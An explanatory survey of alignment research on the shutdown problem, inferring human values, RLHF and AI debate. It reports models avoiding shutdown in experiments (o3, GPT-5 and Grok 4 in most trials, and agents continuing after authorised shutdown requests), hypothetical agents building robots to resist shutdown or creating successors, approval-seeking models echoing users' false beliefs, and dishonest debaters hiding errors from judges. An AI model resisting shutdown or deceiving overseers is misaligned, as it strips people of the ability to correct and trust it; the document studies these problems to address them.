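A neutral agent ignores the risk that its behaviour will get it shut down, and this can make it reckless. Thornley describes an agent that cares about its user's bank balance and can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100. Stealing leads to shutdown 99% of the time and working 1% of the time, so working has an expected value of $100 and stealing has an expected value of $3. The neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more than working whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which they could not do with an agent that resisted. That is reasonable for a theft of $2, but less so if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

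An older philosophical objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to trade its way to a worse outcome. Someone who prefers mint ice cream with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either one, might swap the mint with chips for pistachio and then the pistachio for plain mint. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to avoid it, and so lose its neutrality. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for engineering purposes it is enough that the agent can do it.

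Both faults that Soares and colleagues found in indifference also return. One is the incentive to manage the news. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether late running time is worth $3 or nothing, and the agent will probably be shut down before then if it is worth $3. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only if late running time is worth $3. This raises the agent's expected earnings, given a late shutdown, from $2.50 to $3.33, so a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so uses no resources. Thornley expects the problem to be minor in practice, because such commitments do use resources and the agent would not resist shutdown once it had seen how the coin landed.

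The other fault concerned successors. In the comments on the LessWrong post of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, someone apparently on the team concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about them. A POST agent will create other agents if doing so helps with its goal for every possible time of shutdown. The commenter adds that exact copies would also be neutral, that building a capable agent without this property would probably require a separate training process, and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide the attempt. These are good reasons to expect less trouble than indifference would cause, but they do not provide the guarantee sought in the 2015 paper.

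Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the loss in performance. In one grid, an agent can collect a second coin if it first presses a button that gives it more time. An ordinary agent usually presses it, while a neutral agent presses it half the time. The loss has no limit, since the longer run could contain any number of coins and the neutral agent would still choose at random. Cullen and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. But an agent that values extra time for the work it could do has the same reason to avoid shutdown, so the loss is hard to separate from the benefit. An overseer who wants a longer run can still grant one.

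### Other approaches

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt redefine the goal. They describe a shutdown problem as a causal chain in which the agent's first decision influences a human's instruction, the instruction influences the agent's second decision, and that decision determines whether the agent shuts down, which affects the human's welfare. An agent solves the problem if the human's expected utility reaches a required level, which they set at zero. Success under this definition depends on the human's welfare, whereas Thornley's work concerns the agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) returns to preferences. It models a robot that receives a shutdown instruction along with a human's wishes about a task, and requires, among other things, that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown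 not depend on each other.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and making useful work the only way to achieve it. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown. But its designers must block every easier way to reach that goal, including misbehaving until someone shuts it down.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal. The agent would aim to keep its overseers able to understand and correct it, and would do other work only because they asked. This removes the conflict between a normal goal and obedience that made the 2015 attempts fail. The remaining difficulty is specifying and training the single goal, for which there is no accepted formula.

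Aran Nayebi returned to formal guarantees in 2025, proposing agents with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference to humans, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact, and finally the task. No amount of success at the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proved that such agents behave corrigibly in a version of the off-switch game, and that the chance of a violation stays bounded if they learn the objectives with small errors. The strict ordering avoids having to choose a reward for shutdown that is neither too high nor too low. The proof depends on those errors staying small, which is hard to check in a large neural network.

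AI companies train for similar behaviour without a formal solution. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its Claude models, gives the highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In terms of Thornley's theorems, this is an attempt to make a model care about whether it interferes. Thornley considered that option natural but thought it could not give real assurance.

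### What the early failures show

In 2025 a dispute began over what the failed attempts of a decade earlier show about the shutdown problem. People at MIRI treat them as strong evidence that the problem is hard, because they tried several ways of giving an agent both a useful goal and a willingness to shut down, and each had a serious fault. Critics reply that all of these attempts assumed an expected-utility maximiser, so their failure is weak evidence about other kinds of agent.

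Thornley's results partly support each side. His first theorem predicts interference even without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, so changing the model of the agent is not enough. But the results that make interference likely in useful agents do assume complete preferences, as the 2015 attempts did. Dropping that assumption gives agents that allow shutdown in most of the cases Thornley considers. Both old faults recur in neutral agents, which somewhat favours MIRI's view because it suggests that expected-utility maximisation was not their only source. Even so, a small group working mostly with one type of model searched only a narrow range of approaches, so its failure is modest evidence for that view.

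One commenter said that a version of indifference already solves the narrow switching problem, in which an agent must switch from its normal goal to shutting down when told to. This is largely right, since the corrected agent of 2015 does switch. Its most persistent fault concerned successors, which Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem does not mention. The two sides therefore partly disagree about how much an acceptable solution has to cover.

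Thorstad questions whether any of the theorems shows that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be difficult to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, yet drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may change its mind when a human asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that something is wrong or because the agent cares about following requests. An agent that cares about following requests violates Thornley's condition that it not care whether it manipulates the shutdown button. Thorstad's reply works for agents that care at least a little about people's wishes. Thornley and Soares wanted a safeguard for cases where training had failed to produce even that much concern, so the disagreement is mainly about how badly training is likely to fail.

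Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published in 2023. They considered an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, and assumed that it was equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training data. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to gives a new function that fits the data equally well. Under the new function, shutting down is a mistake for an agent that gives enough weight to the future. If there are many such states, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad replies that trained systems do not generalise like this, and that one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The objection seems right, because the conclusion depends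 mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood.

Thorstad discusses an experiment that directly tested whether current models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to let the shutdown happen, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions.

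In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, interrupted programming work with shutdown requests. They tested seven models in six shutdown scenarios, using 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections. The highest rate of resistance was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one collection, and no model complied fully in every scenario. Some agents kept working even after they had verified that the request was authorised, and gave unfinished work as their reason. Confusion about who was asking cannot explain those cases, and unfinished work is the motive that the theory of the shutdown problem would predict.

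## Inferring values and rationality together, 2015 to 2026

The robot in the off-switch game defers to people because their decisions are evidence of what they want. The general method behind this idea is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998. IRL looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. This appeals to alignment researchers because hand-written reward functions often lead to unintended behaviour. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an AI system never finished the course because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles. A system that infers a person's goal may also achieve it better than the person does, which a system that only copies the person cannot do.

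### Ordinary ambiguity and Christiano's warning

Behaviour never determines a reward function completely. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best actions unchanged. Shifting rewards in time can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose someone receives 90 points whenever a step ends in a certain room and loses 100 points at the next step. If they value a point 10% less for each step of delay, the gain and loss cancel and the room has no effect on what they do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. If an agent follows a standard model of noisy choice, and its environment and discount rate are known, shifts of this kind are essentially the only ambiguity left in its reward function.

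This ambiguity does little harm, since reward functions that differ only in these ways rank all policies in the same order. Other ambiguities disappear with more observation. Someone who always walks to the kitchen may want the kettle or the window, and an observer can find out which by moving the kettle.

But all of this assumes that people choose the best actions for their own goals, apart from random slips. In 2015 Christiano argued that this assumption would fail in the most important cases. He posed the "easy goal inference problem", in which the solver has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The table removes the need to gather data, yet Christiano thought the problem was still wide open. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more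 accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI act like that person. To do better, the AI has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore called the error model, which describes these mistakes, "the main affair". He thought simple error models were good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

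### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this worry as a theorem. They modeled a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases and maps a reward function to a policy. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely.

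The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because p can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. It hardly restricts the planner either, because it rules out only planners that cannot produce π from any reward function.

Suppose Anna is on a diet. She never buys cake, but she eats it whenever a colleague offers it, and afterwards she says she wishes she hadn't. At least five pairs fit this behaviour:

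| Planner | Reward function | What would serve her, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but weak when cake is within reach | Good health | Keeping cake out of reach |
| Perfectly rational | A point for whatever she in fact does in each situation | Leaving everything as it is |
| Perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action | The previous reward function, negated | Stopping her from doing anything she now does |
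| Indifferent, acting the same way whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |
| The first planner, but acting on the opposite of the reward it receives | Bad health | Making her ill |

All five predict exactly the same behaviour, including what she says afterwards. Most people would choose the first, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people and cake.

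Armstrong and Mindermann also considered how badly an AI could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best achievable score and the score the policy gets. They used a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show that every policy has some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. For example, if an AI must choose once between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits its regret to 1, while picking one action outright risks a regret of 2. Watching the person first cannot guarantee a regret below 1, because the person's behaviour is consistent with every reward function.

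Watching Anna in more environments does not help here, although it did with the kettle. The kettle test worked because a rational agent who wants the kettle must follow it, but an observer who doesn't know Anna's planner cannot assume that she is rational. The policy π already covers every situation Anna could be in, and each of the five pairs matches it everywhere. If she moved to an office without cake, the indifferent planner would still fit, because it reproduces whatever she would do there.

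### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule, Occam's razor, could pick out the right pair. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The argument has two steps:

1. No pair that fits π can be much simpler than π. Anyone who has the pair can produce π with one more short instruction, "apply p to R". If the shortest program for π is a million bits long, every fitting pair needs about a million bits too.
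2. Anyone who has π can write down a degenerate pair with a few more instructions. The rational planner is "take the action with the highest reward", and its reward function is "1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other". The anti-rational pair adds two minus signs. The indifferent pair is "output π" with a reward of zero.

The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest possible, whatever the person is like. The sensible pair and its mirror image (the first and last rows of the table) also differ in length by only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

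These results depend on the programming language. They hold in any language that can express the few basic operations briefly, but someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann tried several repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex also fails, because a pair could treat Anna as indifferent on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends.

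The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair must contain a lot of information about which behaviours are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even between occasions for the same person, so they probably do not follow from behaviour in any simple way.

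In NIPS's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer at first found this assumption unjustified but accepted the authors' explanation. The reviewer also thought that the first theorem added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and that the real contribution was the result about simplicity. That seems right, since few people would expect to learn anything about a planner without assuming something about planners.

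### Is this only the problem of induction?

The argument may seem too strong, because similar reasoning applies to physics. Any history of the universe fits the law "these events happen", with no starting conditions, and this theory is not much longer than the simplest one. But physicists do not conclude from this that they can never discover the laws of nature.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong replies by imagining a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Because both theories give the same predictions, no evidence could favour Einstein's over this one, but the choice also makes no practical difference. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also give the same predictions, but an AI will act differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks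 coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, drinking coffee is a mistake, and the person would rather do without it. On another, avoiding heroin is a mistake, because the person would want it after trying it.

This reply answers the charge that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only about induction. The problem of induction concerns unobserved cases, but they give the observer the agent's whole policy. The observer can then predict every action correctly and still be unable to separate the agent's values from its rationality.

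The comparison with physics works better against the conjecture about complexity. The true laws may be the shortest way to generate the history of the universe, which would make theories that merely copy the history slightly longer. Similarly, if Anna's behaviour comes from a wish for health and a weakness for cake, the shortest program for π might compute it from those two parts. The sensible pair would then be slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs that copy π, and the paper doesn't prove otherwise. Still, it would be surprising if the shortest description of a brain divided neatly into a planner and a reward function. Christiano had described human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes. Even if the division exists, the mirror-image pair would be only two minus signs longer, so simplicity would give very little protection against choosing a reward function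 that makes Anna ill.

### Assumptions beyond behaviour

The theorem applies only to methods that use behaviour and simplicity alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that it was "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

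Asking Anna about her goals does not remove the need for such assumptions. Her answers are part of her behaviour, and they are equally consistent with a planner that makes her lie about her goals and one that makes her honest. They are evidence about her reward function only if the observer assumes that she usually means what she says.

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda based on such assumptions, which aimed to combine a person's preferences into a utility function. It started from the comparisons people make when they imagine two outcomes and find one better. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong hoped that a fairly small set of assumptions would let an AI use the vast psychological literature on which behaviours are biases, and guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest. Armstrong also thought programmers often add normative assumptions without noticing. If a clickbait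 filter removes a good article, the programmer who corrects it may think of this as fixing a bug, but is adding a personal judgement about what is worth reading. This tends to work because people have similar values.

Looking inside the agent does not remove the problem either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes an agent whose whole program is known. The agent keeps pressing one of two buttons and changes to the other whenever an outsider presses a switch. It may want to press the first button and be disrupted by the switch, want to press the second and be corrected by it, or want to do whatever the switch indicates. When a questioner at the 2020 talk suggested that real preferences have more structure than this, Armstrong agreed, but said that each added fact about that structure rules out many readings and still leaves far too many.

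Other researchers start with an assumption about how people plan or what they want. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners who search ahead a little, act, and then plan again. The system can infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it. Economists who study choices over time face the same problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they sometimes assume the goal and infer people's beliefs instead. If it is safe to assume that a tennis server wants to win the game, economists can infer from the server's play what the server believes about the chances of winning.

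*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about systems that learn from a record of someone's life. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but require different actions, any method that relies on the record alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, interventions, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible can distinguish the two worlds.

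### Learning the biases from data

A more ambitious response is to learn the planner instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

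They tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned optimally. The other five were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about the risk of slipping, liable to give in to a smaller reward on the way to a larger one, or inclined to take a detour to avoid that temptation. Each agent also had a version that chose with random noise, which made 12 in all. A neural network learned to imitate an agent's planning, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an AI would earn if it planned with the inferred rewards:

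| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is as one would expect from the theorem. When the researchers moved the walls in the grids, the network without the starting point predicted the optimal agent's moves 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the network with it. Yet the rewards inferred by the network without the starting point were almost worthless.

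The learned planners lost some performance because a neural network plans only approximately. For the optimal agent, an exact planning formula scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact formula did better on all six agents without noise, but it scored only about 9% on two of the noisy ones, and its average over all 12 was 71.9%. The noisy cases matter because real people are noisy as well as biased, though the experiment involved no human data. Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning biases and building in the known ones.

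### How much a slightly wrong model costs

If nobody can learn the planner exactly, an approximate model of human choice might still be good enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, worked out which errors in the model leave the inferred reward function equivalent to the true one. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the resulting error in the inferred reward function can be. It used a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Two reward functions at a distance of 0.5 are nearly unrelated.

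If the observer misjudges how noisy a person's choices are, the error is harmless because it scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if the observer is wrong about the discount rate or about how actions lead to outcomes, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small the error.

The room example shows why. Suppose Anna discounts the future by 10% per step, but the observer believes the rate is 9%. The observer might infer that she gains 91,000 points whenever a step ends in a certain room and loses 100,000 at the next step. At 9%, the gain and loss cancel, so this reward function fits her behaviour perfectly. At her real discount rate, each step that ends in the room is worth 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

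Skalse and Abate also proved that a small change in the observed behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred rewards. This holds for every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the rewards, including the standard models of noisy choice. They concluded that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee reliable inference about real people.

These are worst-case results, and a sensible algorithm would not normally infer huge rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest researchers might avoid some of the theorems by restricting which reward functions are allowed, provided the restriction does not exclude the true one. They also suggest replacing their definition of robustness with a more probabilistic one.

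*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives a positive result under a stronger assumption, that a slightly mistaken person behaves exactly as a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward function would. An AI can then learn a reward function that carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The result depends mostly on the assumption, which counts the person's mistakes as part of what they want and requires those mistakes to be small. It would fit an expert who is a little confused about a task better than it would fit Anna.

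A good fit to the data cannot show that an agent is noisily rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance matches that of a noisily rational agent with some reward function. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can therefore always infer a reward function from such a policy, but it may not be the agent's actual one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes weaker assumptions and studies people who are still learning how to get what they want, so their policies change over time.

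### Human feedback and the noisy-choice assumption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, relies on a very simple model of human choice. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual assumption is that

P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

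where r is the value of each answer to the person and β is a measure of how rational they are. If A is better by one point and β is 1, the person chooses A 73% of the time. If β is 3, the figure is 95%, and if β is 0, they might as well toss a coin. With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Its extension to more than two options is called Boltzmann rationality, and it is also the standard model of noisy choice in IRL.

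In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, RLHF fixes the planner in advance and attributes everything except noise to the reward. If people choose longer answers because length looks like effort, the reward model learns to treat length as valuable.

In 2026, Guo proved that when a system learns from randomly chosen pairs of answers, any departure from the Bradley–Terry model eventually makes the number of comparisons needed grow with the square of the number of answers. For 1,000 answers, that means roughly a million comparisons instead of ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. Guo stressed that this does not make RLHF useless.

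Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, questioned whether people always have a preference to find, even before anyone combines the views of people who disagree. They argued that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one from cues in the question. If someone had no preference, a better model of their errors would not reveal one. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

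None of this stopped people from using RLHF. Christiano, who had given the warning in 2015, was the first author of a 2017 paper that established learning from human comparisons as a way to train neural networks. This was consistent with his earlier view. He had called learning from users a particularly promising approach to AI safety, and had expected trouble mainly where an AI must make better decisions than any available expert. When someone compares two short summaries, their errors are usually small next to the real difference in quality. Developers can also use a reward function that is wrong in some situations, as long as training on it yields answers that people prefer to the previous model's. They can check this by asking people again.

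Two works from 2026 deal with known biases one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends controlling for length in evaluations to counter the preference for long answers, and fact-checking to counter the preference for fluent but wrong ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β for comparisons in which bias is likely, so that those comparisons count for less. Each fix is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, because someone has decided that preferring long answers is a mistake and preferring accurate ones is not.

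Some biases are harder to correct because training reinforces them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that standard methods treat the user as all-knowing, when the user may hold false beliefs, and that models which seek approval learn to repeat those beliefs. Developers can correct for this when they know the right answer, but when an answer is too difficult for anyone to assess, they cannot tell which of the raters' choices were mistakes.

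## Obfuscated arguments in AI debate, 2018 to 2020

Human feedback becomes unreliable when an answer is too hard for the raters to assess. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system look for faults in the first one's answer. They hoped this would let raters judge work too hard for them to check alone. The obstacle that emerged over the next two years was that an argument can contain an error that neither system can find.

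### The debate game

In the simplest version of AI debate, two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks one winner, the system that said the most true and useful things.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge hears only part of what could be said about the two places. But if both sides always make their strongest available point, the outcome of that line is evidence about the lines they didn't follow. Developers would use the judge's verdicts to train the systems, and could then ask them for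 answers without holding a debate.

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question. In their one small test, the judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. They then had two programs that could see the whole image take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the correct digit 88.9% of the time. Unlike debaters who use words, however, neither program could misreport the evidence.

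### What unbounded debaters could settle

To find out which questions debate could answer in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. On its own, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a single AI system proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

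With two debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. The proof relies on the standard fact that every such problem can be restated as whether the first player can force a win in some game with a limited number of moves and an easily checked result. The debaters, Alice and Bob, play that game, and if both play perfectly, the one with the right answer wins.

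Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. She has to give a separate count for each half of the range. The true counts are 4 for 1 to 8 and 2 for 9 to 16, so she must overstate at least one of them, perhaps by saying 4 and 3. Bob challenges the second half, and Alice has to split that in turn. After four splits they disagree about a single number, such as 15, and the judge can see that 15 is 3 times 5. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the same debate takes only about 330 splits, although nobody could test all those numbers one by one.

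The method works because Bob always knows which half contains the false count. Irving and colleagues assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. They described the PSPACE result as an analogy because they did not expect practical systems to solve every problem in that class.

### Human debates about physics

Language models could not yet argue well enough to test debate in words, so a team at OpenAI led by Beth Barnes and Christiano had people play the AI systems. *Writeup* describes the experiments, which the team ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air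 bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, with or without a bubble. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes.

Free-form debates did not reach this standard, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one. To prevent this, the team divided the debate into rounds. Each debater made a few claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute.

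The new format made ambiguous wording more of a problem. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air, in which case the displacement does not increase, or only the ice, in which case the displacement increases but the water need not spill. The dishonest debater chose whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

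The team's remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step was attacked afterward, so it cannot tailor its answer to the attack. When the debaters are people, a teammate who has read the debate only up to that point can answer instead.

Dishonest debaters also made claims that were each true but misleading in combination. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the solution, which was to add to every round a standing question about which answer the round's claims really favoured. If the claims were misleading, the honest debater could make that question the subject of the next round.

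Cross-examination also strengthened the theory by letting a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, and even a single line may be too long for the judge to read. But the opponent can question saved copies of a debater about one symbol at a time and show the judge any two answers that conflict.

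Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) used the same assumption to compare several oversight methods by the hardest class of problems each could handle. One commenter objected that no physical machine could play these games perfectly, so arguments about perfect play would not show that any real system was safe. Another replied that knowing what perfect training would produce is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm finds the best policy given unlimited data is a good reason to trust it more. The physics debates were relevant to this dispute because human debaters have limits.

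### Errors that neither debater can find

The difficulty first appeared in 2019, in a problem about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster, and argue that the pressure must differ between the pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

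The prime-counting debate has the same weakness if the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate the rest. Suppose both know the total for one long range, and the dishonest debater adds 8 to it, spreading the excess evenly so that each half is about 4 too high, each quarter about 2, and each eighth about 1. From then on, most of the smaller counts are exactly right, so an honest debater who has to guess which half to challenge will probably end up at a correct one. After 20 splits in total, the chance of reaching an error is roughly 1 in 130,000.

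In August 2020, to test the team's rules against determined opponents, Barnes asked in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people good at both physics and deception. They would argue against trained honest debaters, who would earn $30 an hour. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had five minutes to judge the final round. To qualify, they had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question wrongly, which ensured that the physics in the debates would be hard for them.

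In December Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often produce an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know contains an error that neither can find efficiently. In their general recipe, the debater picks a claim related to the answer they have to defend. The claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends those arguments in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough useful false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

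An example from formal logic shows why the error becomes hard to find. Write "X → Y" for "if X, then Y", and suppose both debaters know that F is false. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that both consider 50% likely, and argues for F with two claims:

1. A
2. A → F

Exactly one of these two claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. To defend the first claim, A, the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and argues for B → A and for (B → A) → A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The second claim splits in the same way with a third statement, C. There are now four claims, each equally likely to be the only false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims without adding an error. After 20 levels there are about a million claims, and an honest debater who guesses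 at each level has about one chance in a million of reaching the false one.

Cross-examination doesn't help here, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either. The judge also can't reject every long argument, since honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps with less than half of it filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest debater can claim that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, which is the same claim an honest debater makes about an obfuscated argument. The judge therefore has to either accept arguments in which nobody can find an error, and let some false answers win, or reject them and make some true answers lose.

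### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody has found. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is not prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never errs. The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies:

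1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

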